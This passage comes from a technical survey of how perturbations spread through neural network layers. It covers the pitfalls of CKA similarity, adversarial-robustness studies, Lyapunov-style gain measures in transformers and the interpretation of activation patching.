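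CKA → (1 / (n − 1)) × (‖x‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √D,

where x is the centered activation of that input before it moves, the average is over the whole batch, and D is the effective number of dimensions the activations occupy. For a typical input among 10,000, with D = 25, the limit is about 0.0005. One extreme activation can therefore make two otherwise identical sets look unrelated.

Moving a large group of points can also lower CKA sharply, even when the group keeps its shape. Davari and colleagues generated two clouds of 10,000 random points each and moved one away from the other. CKA between the original and altered sets soon fell below 0.2. They then took a trained image classifier's activations for 10,000 images and moved some of them in a direction that left the boundaries between classes intact. CKA fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier still sorted both sets with more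 than 90% accuracy. The effect of a shift on CKA therefore depends on the other inputs in the batch. A large shift applied to every input leaves CKA at 1, while the same shift applied to a random half can push it close to 0.

High-variance directions also dominate the score. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and a perturbation leaves the first alone but replaces the second with unrelated values of the same spread. CKA is then 100² / (100² + 1²), or 0.9999. If the network reads its answer from the second coordinate, the perturbation destroys the answer but barely affects CKA. Davari and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which removing low-variance directions from real activations significantly reduced the accuracy of probes but hardly changed CKA.

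CKA can be manipulated with little change in a model's accuracy. Davari and colleagues retrained a classifier so that a map of CKA between its layers resembled a chosen picture, such as a Christmas tree or a goblin. Its accuracy was 85.9% before retraining and stayed above 85%. They advise particular caution when a model's training procedure is unknown, as with pretrained models downloaded from the internet, which is also when an operator would worry about tampering.

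### Similarity that comes from the inputs or the batch size

Two photographs with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in the first few layers of almost any network, so CKA can be high even if the network has learned nothing. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, using the first layer of ResNets and 20 small images. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one, and CKA between them was 0.99. CKA was only 0.95 between the trained network and a version fine-tuned on similar images, although these two should have had more in common.

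Their correction computes a Gram matrix from the raw inputs and subtracts the best-fitting multiple of it from each layer's Gram matrix before comparing the layers. The scores then fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the related pair, which is the expected order. But the correction is incomplete. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) considers inputs with a symmetry, a transformation that leaves their pairwise similarities unchanged. Two networks can differ only in that one responds to the transformed inputs as the other responds to the originals. The method subtracts the same matrix from both, so any difference between their Gram matrices remains.

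Small batches inflate CKA too. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses how the standard score drifts toward 1 when a layer has more neurons than the batch has inputs, even if the two sets of activations are unrelated. For independent random numbers, the expected score is roughly p / (n + p), where p is the number of neurons and n is the number of inputs. With 768 neurons and 100 inputs, it is about 0.88. Real activations occupy fewer dimensions, so the inflation is usually smaller, but a CKA of 0.9 from a small batch may be very weak evidence of similarity. Debiased versions of CKA correct for this and can take negative values.

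### The need for a batch and for matching positions

CKA is undefined for a single input because centering reduces the input's representation to zeros. An operator therefore cannot use it directly to check whether one request is suspicious. The rows can be the tokens of a text instead of whole inputs, but the calculation still needs a clean version of the same text.

Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames*, offer a possible way to use CKA without a batch of images. They apply a set of tiny changes to a single image and follow the resulting directions through the layers. These directions can replace the batch in CKA to compare two representations of one image. Mostly, though, they track the set's stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It indicates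 roughly how many separate directions are left.

In a ResNet50, random noise started with the highest stable rank on average over 40 photographs, but its stable rank fell quickly. Directions from ordinary edits, such as a change in brightness or a slight rotation, mostly persisted until the final classification layer. This fits Rothauge and colleagues' finding in their ResNet that a network can damp random noise while amplifying other changes of the same size. But stable rank doesn't measure gain, because it falls both when most directions shrink and when one direction grows much faster than the rest.

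A typo can also change how a language model's input is divided into tokens. If a misspelled word becomes three tokens instead of one, every later token moves two places to the right. The same row of X and Y then corresponds to different words, and CKA falls even if the model handles the misspelling correctly. Cutting both texts to the same number of tokens makes the matrices the same size but does not realign their rows. Euclidean and cosine distances between tokens at the same position have the same weakness, which is one reason to compare only the last token or an average over all positions.

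### Clean and adversarial images

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) made the most direct use of CKA to follow a perturbation through the layers, in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*. They compared ordinary image classifiers with adversarially trained ones, which learn from attacked images as well as clean ones. The classifiers were Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and ResNet-50s on two subsets of ImageNet. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the ImageNet subsets, and refined the change over 20 steps. The researchers computed CKA between the representations of clean and attacked images at every layer, counting each convolution, normalization, activation function and pooling step as a separate layer. They used batches of 1,024 images and an estimator that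 avoids the bias caused by small batches.

In the ordinary networks, CKA stayed high for at most the first third of the layers and fell to nearly zero by the final layer. In the adversarially trained networks, it stayed high in almost all layers and fell only in about the last ten. The pattern also appeared with other similarity measures.

Cianfarani and colleagues infer from high CKA between clean and perturbed representations that early layers are robust to adversarial perturbations, even in ordinary networks. This is only weak evidence of robustness. The attacked images are nearly identical to the clean ones pixel by pixel, so their Gram matrices start out nearly identical too, and Cui and colleagues showed that even random early layers largely preserve the similarities among their inputs. High CKA in these layers means that the perturbation has not yet substantially changed the similarities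 among images in the batch. The difference between clean and perturbed representations may already have started to grow, because it can grow several-fold and still be small compared with the distances between images.

An attack can change many of a network's answers even when CKA between its clean and attacked activations is high. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's clean and attacked activations were similar until close to the end of the network, yet its accuracy fell from 87.6% on clean test images to 44.2% on attacked ones. At least 43% of the images therefore went from correctly to incorrectly classified. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 0%. CKA ranks the two networks correctly, but the size of the fall in CKA is a poor guide to how many answers change.

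Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, found the same contrast in ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Near the end of the network, clean and attacked images produced very different activations after standard training, but similar ones after adversarial training. This held whether the networks used ordinary training on labels, contrastive learning (in which the network learns without labels to give two altered versions of an image similar activations), or a version of contrastive learning that does use labels.

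In one of their networks, similarity fell in the middle layers instead. Ghofrani and colleagues had trained this network with adversarial contrastive learning, then frozen it and added a classifier. When they continued adversarial training on the whole network, similarity fell less and accuracy under attack improved. Training with stronger attacks also raised similarity, especially in the late layers. They conclude that greater similarity between clean and attacked activations makes a network more robust. The experiments show that similarity and robustness are correlated, but each change in training could have affected both, and nobody varied similarity alone.

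Ghofrani and colleagues also report that adversarial training makes different networks resemble one another. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) tested that claim with several similarity measures in addition to CKA. The other measures agreed with CKA for networks trained on ImageNet, but on other datasets there was no clear relation, so the result here depended more on the dataset than on the measure.

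### CKA as a sign of attack

All of these experiments compare each attacked image with its clean original, which a monitor does not have. In *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers*, Lemarchant, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided the need for the original by comparing layers with each other within one run. They computed CKA between every pair of layers in a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. They used clean images to establish the normal pattern, then measured how far the pattern under attack departed from it. CKA needs a batch, so they used four images, the smallest batch they considered workable. They tested the method on 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

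To grade the signal, they measured how much its distribution for attacked images overlapped with its distribution for clean ones, on a scale where 1 means that the two are identical. Even at the layers that reacted most, the overlap was between 0.91 and 0.99. These results for one of the models, ViT-S/16, show what the signal responded to:

| Attack | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Overlap with clean images |
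|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 81.4% | |
| Iterative (PGD) | 0.001 | 51.4% | 0.99 |
| Iterative (PGD) | 0.01 | 6.5% | 0.99 |
| Single-step (fast gradient sign) | 0.031 | 8.9% | 0.97 |
| Single-step (fast gradient sign) | 0.062 | 10.6% | 0.93 |

CKA barely changed under the most damaging attack in the table, and changed slightly more under a less damaging one with six times the pixel change. Lemarchant and colleagues also conclude that their signals respond to the size of a perturbation and not to its success. They were more hopeful about two signals from outside the hidden layers: the balance of coarse and fine detail in the image and the uncertainty of the model's output.

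The batch size may explain part of the failure. With four images and hundreds of neurons, CKA's upward bias is close to its maximum, so an attack can change the score only slightly. Larger batches would reduce the bias, but one attacked image among a thousand ordinary ones would be only a small part of the batch.

### Six ways to perturb a text

For language models, the broadest comparison of measures is *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, September 2026). Chan and colleagues altered 300 passages of at least 128 tokens from Wikipedia articles in six ways, at rates of 5%, 30% and 50%. They ran the passages through four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, but measured CKA between the clean and perturbed runs only in the smallest GPT-2. Before computing CKA, they removed the five dimensions with the highest variance to keep them from dominating the score.

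They measured the effect on the output in two ways. Output change is the number of single edits needed to turn the text generated in one run into the text from the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Negative log-likelihood measures predictive confidence. It is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens the model has to predict, so a higher value means that the model gave them less probability. At a rate of 30%, the smallest GPT-2 had these results:

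| Perturbation | Keeps the number of tokens | Output change | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 3.92 |
| Random characters | not always | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | not always | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | yes | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | not always | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | not always | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | yes | 0.39 | 6.02 |

Random characters and typos were the most disruptive by output change, and they also had the lowest CKA scores. Random tokens were the worst by negative log-likelihood. The mildest perturbation was shuffling by one output measure and synonyms by the other. The two output measures can also move in opposite directions. When Chan and colleagues raised the rate of random characters from 30% to 50%, output change rose from 0.88 to 0.93, but negative log-likelihood fell from 7.21 to 6.73.

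Random characters and typos often change how the text divides into tokens, so some of the fall in CKA comes from comparing the wrong tokens with each other. This makes the agreement between CKA and output change less impressive. Chan and colleagues warn about this mismatch, but their data do not separate its effect from real changes in the representations. The disagreement between the output measures does not depend on CKA. Random tokens and random words changed the output by nearly the same amount, but negative log-likelihood differed by more than 1, so the typical probability was about 3.3 times lower with random tokens.

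A more controlled experiment compared an attack with random edits at the same positions. The attack, HotFlip, uses gradients to shortlist 50 replacement tokens for each chosen position and keeps the one that most increases the model's negative log-likelihood. With 30% of positions open to attack in the smallest GPT-2, negative log-likelihood rose to 11.03 under the attack and 8.52 under random replacement, while output change reached 0.64 and 0.57. CKA was also lower for the attack, so here all three measures indicate that the attack had a larger effect. Shifted tokens cannot explain the difference, because both kinds of edit replace one token with one token. Both output measures were higher for the attack than for random edits in all six models, at both 5% and 30%.

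## Where differences grow and where the network damps them

Running a network on a particular perturbation gives one gain per layer. Researchers summarize these gains with the Lyapunov exponent, which comes from the study of dynamical systems and measures how fast two nearby trajectories separate. They treat the layers as steps in time.

### The finite-time Lyapunov exponent

If a difference passes through L layers with gains g₁ to g_L, its finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the average natural logarithm of the gain:

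(log g₁ + … + log g_L) / L = (1/L) log( ‖δ after layer L‖ / ‖δ at the input‖ )

An exponent of 0.69 means that the difference doubles per layer on average, and a negative exponent means that it shrinks. The relative exponent subtracts the average log growth of the residual stream. A made-up sequence of five layers shows how far the two can differ:

| Layer | Gain | Log gain | Growth of the stream | Log gain minus log growth |
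|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.10 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.18 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 1.2 | −0.29 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 1.25 | −0.92 |
| Average | | 0.235 | | −0.045 |

The difference ends up 3.24 times as large as it began, so the exponent is positive. The stream grows by a factor of 4.05, so the difference shrinks by a fifth relative to the stream and the relative exponent is negative. Neither average helps locate the amplification, because reordering the per-layer values would leave both averages unchanged. A researcher has to look at the per-layer values themselves to see that the difference peaks after layer 3, at 7.2 times its original size.

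These exponents also measure how a single perturbation grows or shrinks. Farid instead uses the perturbation that grows most, by taking the largest singular value of the Jacobian of the whole stack of layers. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines an exponent for every singular value, which gives a spectrum. In the three-layer network of the opening example, the singular values are 6 and 1, so the exponents are (log 6)/3 ≈ 0.60 and (log 1)/3 = 0, one for each of the two perturbations tried there.

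### How training changes the layers of Pythia

Pythia is a family of open language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Farid measured eleven checkpoints of the 6-layer Pythia-70M and six of the 12-layer Pythia-160M, using eight prompts of 16 tokens. For each layer, he computed the relative exponent of the direction that the layer stretches most. He also computed the (absolute) exponent of the whole stack and a ratio he calls coherence:

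coherence = log(largest singular value of the stack) / sum of log(largest singular value of each layer)

Coherence is 1 if every layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. For the three-layer example, it is log 6 / log 24, or 0.56.

| | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
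| Relative exponent, mean over layers | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

By the end of training, a typical layer of Pythia-70M could amplify a perturbation in some direction about ten times as much as the residual stream grew. The last layer's exponent had fallen from 0.53 to 0.22 by step 128, and all the layers became more expansive only after that. But the exponent of the whole stack hardly changed after the first 3% of training.

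An exponent of 0.58 over 12 layers means that the trained Pythia-160M amplifies the worst-case direction by a factor of about 1,000. A coherence of 0.22 implies that multiplying the layers' individual maximum gains would instead give a factor of more than 10¹³. Each layer's largest possible gain is therefore a poor predictor of how a real difference grows, at least in these two small models.

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) found similarly poor alignment in three larger models. They computed exact layer Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples, then compared the 64 leading output directions of each layer with the 64 leading input directions of the next. The overlap was at or near what random directions would give. The same was largely true of OLMo before training, so training can't be the only cause of the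 mismatch.

Training did concentrate the growth in fewer directions. Fernando and Guitchounts measured this by effective rank, which estimates how many directions make up most of a Jacobian's total squared stretch. For all of OLMo's layers together, it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after. In Llama, which has 4,096 dimensions, it was about 436 for the last layer alone but only 6.7 for all 32 layers together. A low effective rank doesn't show that the other directions shrank, so it is too weak to support their conclusion that only about seven directions survive Llama's layers. If seven directions had a gain of 1,000 and the other 4,089 had a gain of 1, the effective rank would also be about 7, although nothing had shrunk.

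### Growth by component

Jaca and colleagues calculated how much each part of a layer contributed to the growth of differences in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and repeated the analysis on Phi-4-mini.

In every layer, the MLP block could amplify at least one direction. Its average squared gain for a random direction exceeded 1 in all but the first few layers and rose toward the end of the network.

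Jaca and colleagues argue that when attention averages the changed value vectors, it cannot amplify a difference beyond the norm of the value and output matrices, so any further amplification must come from changes in the attention weights. This is true of the worst-affected token but not of the text as a whole, because many positions can copy one token's change. The researchers found that attention's largest gain over the whole text exceeded 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the text's length, and copying may account for part of this. Attention had also not concentrated on single tokens, so its weights could still change. Their entropy, which measures how evenly attention is spread, stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 of its maximum.

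Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention and MLP blocks stretch the difference, normalization counteracts them and the residual connection carries the difference forward.

As an account of the residual stream, this is incomplete. Normalization acts only on the copy that a block reads, so it limits what the block adds but cannot shrink the difference already in the stream. If the incoming difference is δ and the block's contribution to it is c, then

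‖δ + c‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖c‖² + 2 δ · c.

The difference shrinks only if c points against δ strongly enough for the last term to outweigh ‖c‖². Any damping in the stream therefore has to come from the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, which Jaca and colleagues classify as expansive. The norms of the blocks' Jacobians don't show which blocks damped the difference, because a norm doesn't indicate whether c opposes δ.

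When Jaca and colleagues moved one token's embedding slightly and tracked the resulting difference through the network, it grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last layers. They suggest that the late shrinkage reflects the model's next-token prediction settling, which is plausible but untested. The pattern varies between models. Some suppress an early spike sooner, and others accumulate the difference until the late layers.

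### The quasi-Lyapunov exponent

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about depth in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*. They report that the shallow layers of a 40-layer Qwen2 model mostly damp perturbations while the deep layers, which they call chaotic, amplify them.

They changed one coordinate of one token's activation by 0.01, or by 1% of its value, and measured how the next layer's output changed. For each output coordinate, they took the logarithm of the ratio of its change to the original change. They called the coordinate divergent if this "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" was positive and convergent if it was negative. The published map comes from the sentence "Cats are animals".

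Scoring coordinates separately can hide growth. The model's activations have 5,120 coordinates per token. If a perturbation of size 1 changes each of one token's coordinates by 0.1, every coordinate counts as convergent, yet the length of the difference is 0.1 × √5,120, or about 7.2. A divergent coordinate does prove that the perturbation grew, because a difference is at least as long as its largest entry. The evidence for growth in deep layers is therefore more reliable than the evidence for damping in shallow ones.

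This evidence still covers only a few arbitrary directions. Earlier layers reshape a real difference before it reaches a deep layer, and there is no evidence that it is still confined to one coordinate of one token when it arrives. That may be why Li and colleagues see growth where Jaca and colleagues see shrinkage. Li and colleagues also compare absolute sizes, even though they measured the activations lengthening by about 8% per layer from layer 10 to layer 38.

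As further support for chaos, they report that setting the smallest 5% of activation entries to zero at every layer cut accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions by more than 20%. This shows that the model depends on small activations, but not that a small initial difference grows, because the experiment introduces a new disturbance at each layer.

### Recovery after an injected change

Other researchers add a vector to the residual stream and test whether later layers remove it. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did this in Llama 3.1 8B to see whether the model could report changes to its own activations. They built vectors for concepts such as origami or betrayal, added one to the tokens of one of ten sentences, and asked the model which sentence they had altered. When they injected the vector at layer 2, the model chose correctly up to 88% of the time,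 compared with 10% for guessing. Its accuracy was at or below chance for injections at layer 11 or later.

To explain the difference, Hahami and colleagues compared the perturbed and baseline streams layer by layer. Their cosine similarity returned toward 1, and the component of their difference along the injected vector decayed roughly exponentially. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the network actively attenuates the disturbance.

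The cosine similarity would have risen even without attenuation. Suppose the injected difference is at right angles to the clean stream and half as long, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.89. If the stream then grows by a factor of 4.3, as it does in GPT-2 small, and the difference stays the same size, the similarity rises to 0.993. The decay along the injected vector is better evidence of attenuation because it doesn't depend on the length of the stream, and later blocks must have written in the opposite direction to produce it.

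Although the injected direction faded, its effect on the prediction grew, because attention had carried the information to another position in a different form. In a five-sentence version of the task, with the injection at layer 2, every attention head in layer 3 shifted its attention most strongly toward the altered sentence. The answer read through the logit lens was the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. Someone who tracked only the injected direction would have wrongly concluded that the network was recovering over these layers.

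### Feature directions and mixtures

There is a theoretical reason to expect damping to depend on direction. Many researchers believe that language models represent more features, such as grammatical gender or the language of a text, than they have dimensions. If so, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles, and each active feature produces a small false signal along others. A network that computes with these features would need to suppress the false signals while still responding to the features themselves.

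In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. They rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 toward a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations had almost no effect, and the movement increased clearly only at larger angles. They call the flat part of this response an activation plateau.

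They then asked whether a mixture of two directions leaves the plateau as easily as either direction alone. Let x and y be the amounts of the perturbation along the two directions when the response reaches a threshold, and let x₁ and y₁ be the amounts needed along each direction alone. They fitted the exponent p in

(x / x₁)^p + (y / y₁)^p = 1.

If p is 2, the effect depends only on the perturbation's overall length after each axis is rescaled, but if p is larger than 2, a mixture of directions has less effect than a single direction of the same rescaled length. For two equally sensitive directions, the formula implies that an even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long to have the same effect as either direction alone. The last column below applies this to the median p.

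| Directions | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra length for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast between matched prompts, such as "he" and "she" | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 4.6% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 3.1% |
| Directions optimized for a large downstream effect | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.6% |
| Differences between random activations | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 0.3% |
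| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 0.3% |
| Highest variance | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | −0.5% |

The result for contrast directions held in six models and at several perturbation and measurement layers. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated these directions toward random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The effect is small, since the network tolerates only about 5% more of a mixture. They expect a stronger effect for the model's true features, which the contrast directions only approximate. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, which corresponds to about 12% to 15% more.

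They also acknowledge possible explanations for the plateaus other than error correction. The network might be generally robust to small changes, or it might push any unusual activation back toward the region ordinary inputs occupy. Either effect would still count as damping.

### Why one number per layer is not enough

The value of p does not reflect how sensitive the network is to each direction, because the formula rescales both axes. That sensitivity varied far more than p did. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the response by the change in output probabilities, it was up to about 70 times larger in the most responsive directions than in the least responsive. In Rothauge and colleagues' ResNet, the growth of a perturbation also depended on its direction.

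Ostrow and colleagues found that perturbations along the directions in which a language model's activations vary most tend to grow more than perturbations in random directions. Testing with random noise may therefore underestimate how much the network amplifies a change that resembles ordinary variation in its inputs. They also warn against averaging Jacobians over texts. If a unit perturbation produces the response (1, 0) in one text and (−1, 0) in another, the average response is zero, although the gain is 1 in both.

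The gain also depends on the size of the perturbation. In the middle layers of their model, Jaca and colleagues found that the difference was almost exactly proportional to the initial perturbation, with a fitted exponent of 0.993. This is compatible with activation plateaus, because nearly any smooth function responds proportionally to small enough changes, and a plateau only means that the ratio is low. A rotation of 20 or 30 degrees can fall outside this proportional range and have a much larger gain.

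When perturbations are very small, rounding errors dominate. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) compares perturbations of size 0.1 and 10⁻¹⁰. The larger ones grew roughly as predicted from the singular values, while the smaller ones reached very large gains in late layers almost regardless of direction. Rounding probably explains part of these gains. If rounding alone makes two runs differ by 10⁻⁶, dividing by an initial difference of 10⁻¹⁰ gives a gain of 10,000 without any real amplification. Jaca and colleagues saw a related effect, in which sufficiently small perturbations all ended up at the same minimum size, set by the precision of the 16-bit numbers in the computation.

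A useful profile of a network therefore includes the gain at each layer for the actual perturbation and for random perturbations of equal size, each measured at several sizes. Injecting vectors into the activations does not fully substitute for changing the input, because an injected vector may be one that no small input change could produce. Ren, Luo and Li (2026) point out in *APEX* that a small input change ε can produce only activation differences of the form Jε, where J is the Jacobian of the layers before those activations. These differences usually cover a small part of the possible directions.

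### Whether a forward pass can be chaotic

A positive finite-time exponent does not establish chaos. A network that doubles its input in each of six layers has an exponent of 0.69, yet its output is predictable. Chaos usually means that nearby trajectories keep separating exponentially over unlimited time, while remaining in a bounded region and never settling into a cycle. Ostrow and colleagues note that a forward pass stops after a fixed number of layers, so the limit that defines a true Lyapunov exponent does not exist. Each layer also has its own weights, so the computation does not repeat a single rule. Farid summarized about 200 papers on language models as dynamical systems and found none that tests for periodic orbits or period doubling across layers, both routine checks in studies of chaos.

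"Chaotic" has a precise meaning for very wide networks with random weights, because one can keep adding layers with the same statistics. Depending on the variance of the weights and the slope of the activation function, nearby inputs either converge with depth, which theorists call the ordered case, or separate, which they call the chaotic case. This definition does not apply to a trained network of fixed depth.

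A looped transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly, comes closer to one. This repetition makes chaos possible but does not guarantee it. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) follows small errors through up to 60 repeats. A slight rotation of the activations left the decoded output correct, and the resulting difference shrank, halving in the same time whether the rotation was 0.001 or 0.1 radians.

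Jaca and colleagues base most of their case for chaos on text generation, where the model's output becomes part of its next input. In about 90% of their pairs of runs, both runs at first chose the same tokens, and the difference between their activations could shrink. Then one token differed and the texts separated abruptly. An exponential curve generally fitted this pattern poorly, and they say that because tokens are discrete, the exponent can't be estimated robustly.

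A single forward pass is better described as sensitive in some directions than as chaotic. The trained Pythia-160M amplifies a difference in its most sensitive direction about a thousandfold, so an initial difference of one millionth has grown to about one thousandth when the pass ends.

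## Finding the layers that cause a changed answer: activation patching

Gains show where the clean and perturbed runs move apart, but a large difference may not affect the answer. Activation patching tests whether it does by copying some activations from the clean run into the perturbed run and checking whether the original answer returns.

### Three runs and a recovery score

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model should complete with "Paris". Replacing the landmark with the Colosseum changes the right answer to "Rome". After a clean run on the original prompt and a perturbed run on the changed one, patching adds a third run. The model processes the changed prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP block at one position, with its saved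 value from the clean run. The model then computes everything downstream from this mix of clean and perturbed activations.

The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest. The readout is usually the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the rival, here "Paris" minus "Rome". The recovery is the share of the lost readout that the patch restores:

recovery = (patched − perturbed) / (clean − perturbed)

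If the readout is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the perturbed run and 1 in the patched run, the recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. A recovery of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the readout. Recovery can also fall outside this range. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes attention heads that consistently lower the score of the right answer, so a patch that restores only the helpful components can push the recovery above 1.

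Some researchers record only whether the correct answer returns, which can overstate or understate a component's effect. In the example, the patch restores only half of the readout, but it counts as a complete success because the readout becomes positive and the model answers "Paris". Suppose instead that two components each restore 1.5. Patching either one alone raises the readout only to −0.5, so the answer stays wrong and both components count as irrelevant, even though patching them together raises the readout to 1 and restores the answer.

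The continuous readout can rise even when a patch only damages the model. If the damage makes "Paris" and "Rome" equally likely, the readout rises from −2 to 0, a recovery of 0.33, although the patch has restored no information about the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" separately.

### Patches that succeed by construction

In the three-layer example, copying the whole clean activation restored the output wherever the copy was made. The same happens in a transformer if a researcher replaces the whole residual stream after some layer, at every position, because the later layers then receive exactly what they received in the clean run. Recovery would be 1 at every depth, even if the perturbation did all its damage in a single layer. Localizing the damage therefore requires a partial patch, which can fail to restore the output.

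Some smaller patches also succeed automatically. The next token depends only on the last layer's activation at the final position, so patching that activation always gives full recovery. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses such a patch only to check that the code works. In one experiment, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) patches only the position where two prompts differ, because patching every position would be uninformative.

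The guarantee covers only one forward pass. When a model writes a longer answer, each new token attends to the keys and values stored for the prompt, and those from layers before the patch still come from the perturbed run. A patch can therefore restore the first word of a solution without restoring the rest.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, show that patching results depend heavily on which positions are patched. They studied Laya, a small model that chooses among options. Each option has a name, a description and a marker token that the model uses to compute the option's score. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of Laya usually followed the name. Patching clean activations into the name tokens restored the right choice in early layers, while patching them into the markers restored it from layer 16 of 28. Patching all the changed positions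 together gave a recovery of at least 0.86 at every layer, which hides this shift from names to markers. In a separate intervention that supports the shift, blocking attention from each marker to its own name in layers 14 to 17 cut the share of answers that followed the name from 67% to 16%.

A similar shift happens with damaged text. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, corrupted number sequences for a 10-layer transformer without MLP blocks. In the first layer, patching a corrupted position changed the right answer's score about 20 times as much as patching an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching intact positions had the larger effect, and near the end nearly all of the effect was at the final position. Five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same progression on misspelled or replaced words, at depths that varied by task. Garg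 and Beck averaged absolute changes, so their results don't show whether a patch raised or lowered the right answer's score.

In both studies, recovery at a given layer shows where the relevant information is at that depth, not necessarily where the network computed it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a clean activation from layer 20 already contains the results of 19 clean layers. Full recovery there therefore does not show that layer 20 caused the failure.

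A bug can also produce suspiciously uniform recovery. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports recovery of about 1 or more at every layer of StableLM-2, averaging 1.38 on control questions, and attributes it to an invalid patch. Part of the reasoning is that recovery can't legitimately exceed 1, which is too strict, since leaving out harmful components can push recovery above 1. But an equally strong effect at every layer would be suspicious even if no value exceeded 1.

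### How redundancy hides a cause

Suppose two components, A and B, carry the difference between the runs. The result of a single patch depends on how the network combines A and B and on the direction of the patch. Researchers can restore clean activations in the perturbed run, as above, or insert perturbed activations into the clean run.

| What the right answer requires | Restoring A alone | Breaking A alone |
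|---|---|---|
| Both A and B clean | No recovery | The answer changes |
| Either A or B clean | Full recovery | The answer stays the same |

In the first row, the perturbation acts through two routes, each enough to change the answer, so restoring one component at a time reveals no cause. In the second row, A and B are redundant copies, so breaking one at a time misses both. Running both kinds of patch distinguishes these cases, though real components usually fall in between.

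Networks can also compensate during the experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which become active when another head is disabled, and cite a measurement in which they restored about 70% of the lost effect. A head that normally adds 1 to the readout would then appear to add only 0.3.

Redundancy within a single activation causes a related error. To test whether a model uses some piece of information, researchers often train a probe to find it, remove the direction the probe reads, and see whether the model's accuracy falls. Jiang found that a new probe trained after the removal was as accurate as the first in every case tested, because other directions still carried the information. When Jiang removed directions until no linear probe could beat chance, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions reduced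 it by less than 3%.

Testing one component at a time also doesn't show whether its effect would be the same after another component changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measure how much remains undetermined in an idealized case where each component's output is a single number, the components influence one another linearly, and the readout is a cubic polynomial in their outputs. Single patches leave 3 of the polynomial's 10 dimensions undetermined with two components, and 40 of 56 with five.

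The remedy is to add runs that set both outputs. If Y is the readout, the interaction between A and B is

Y(both changed) − Y(only A changed) − Y(only B changed) + Y(neither changed).

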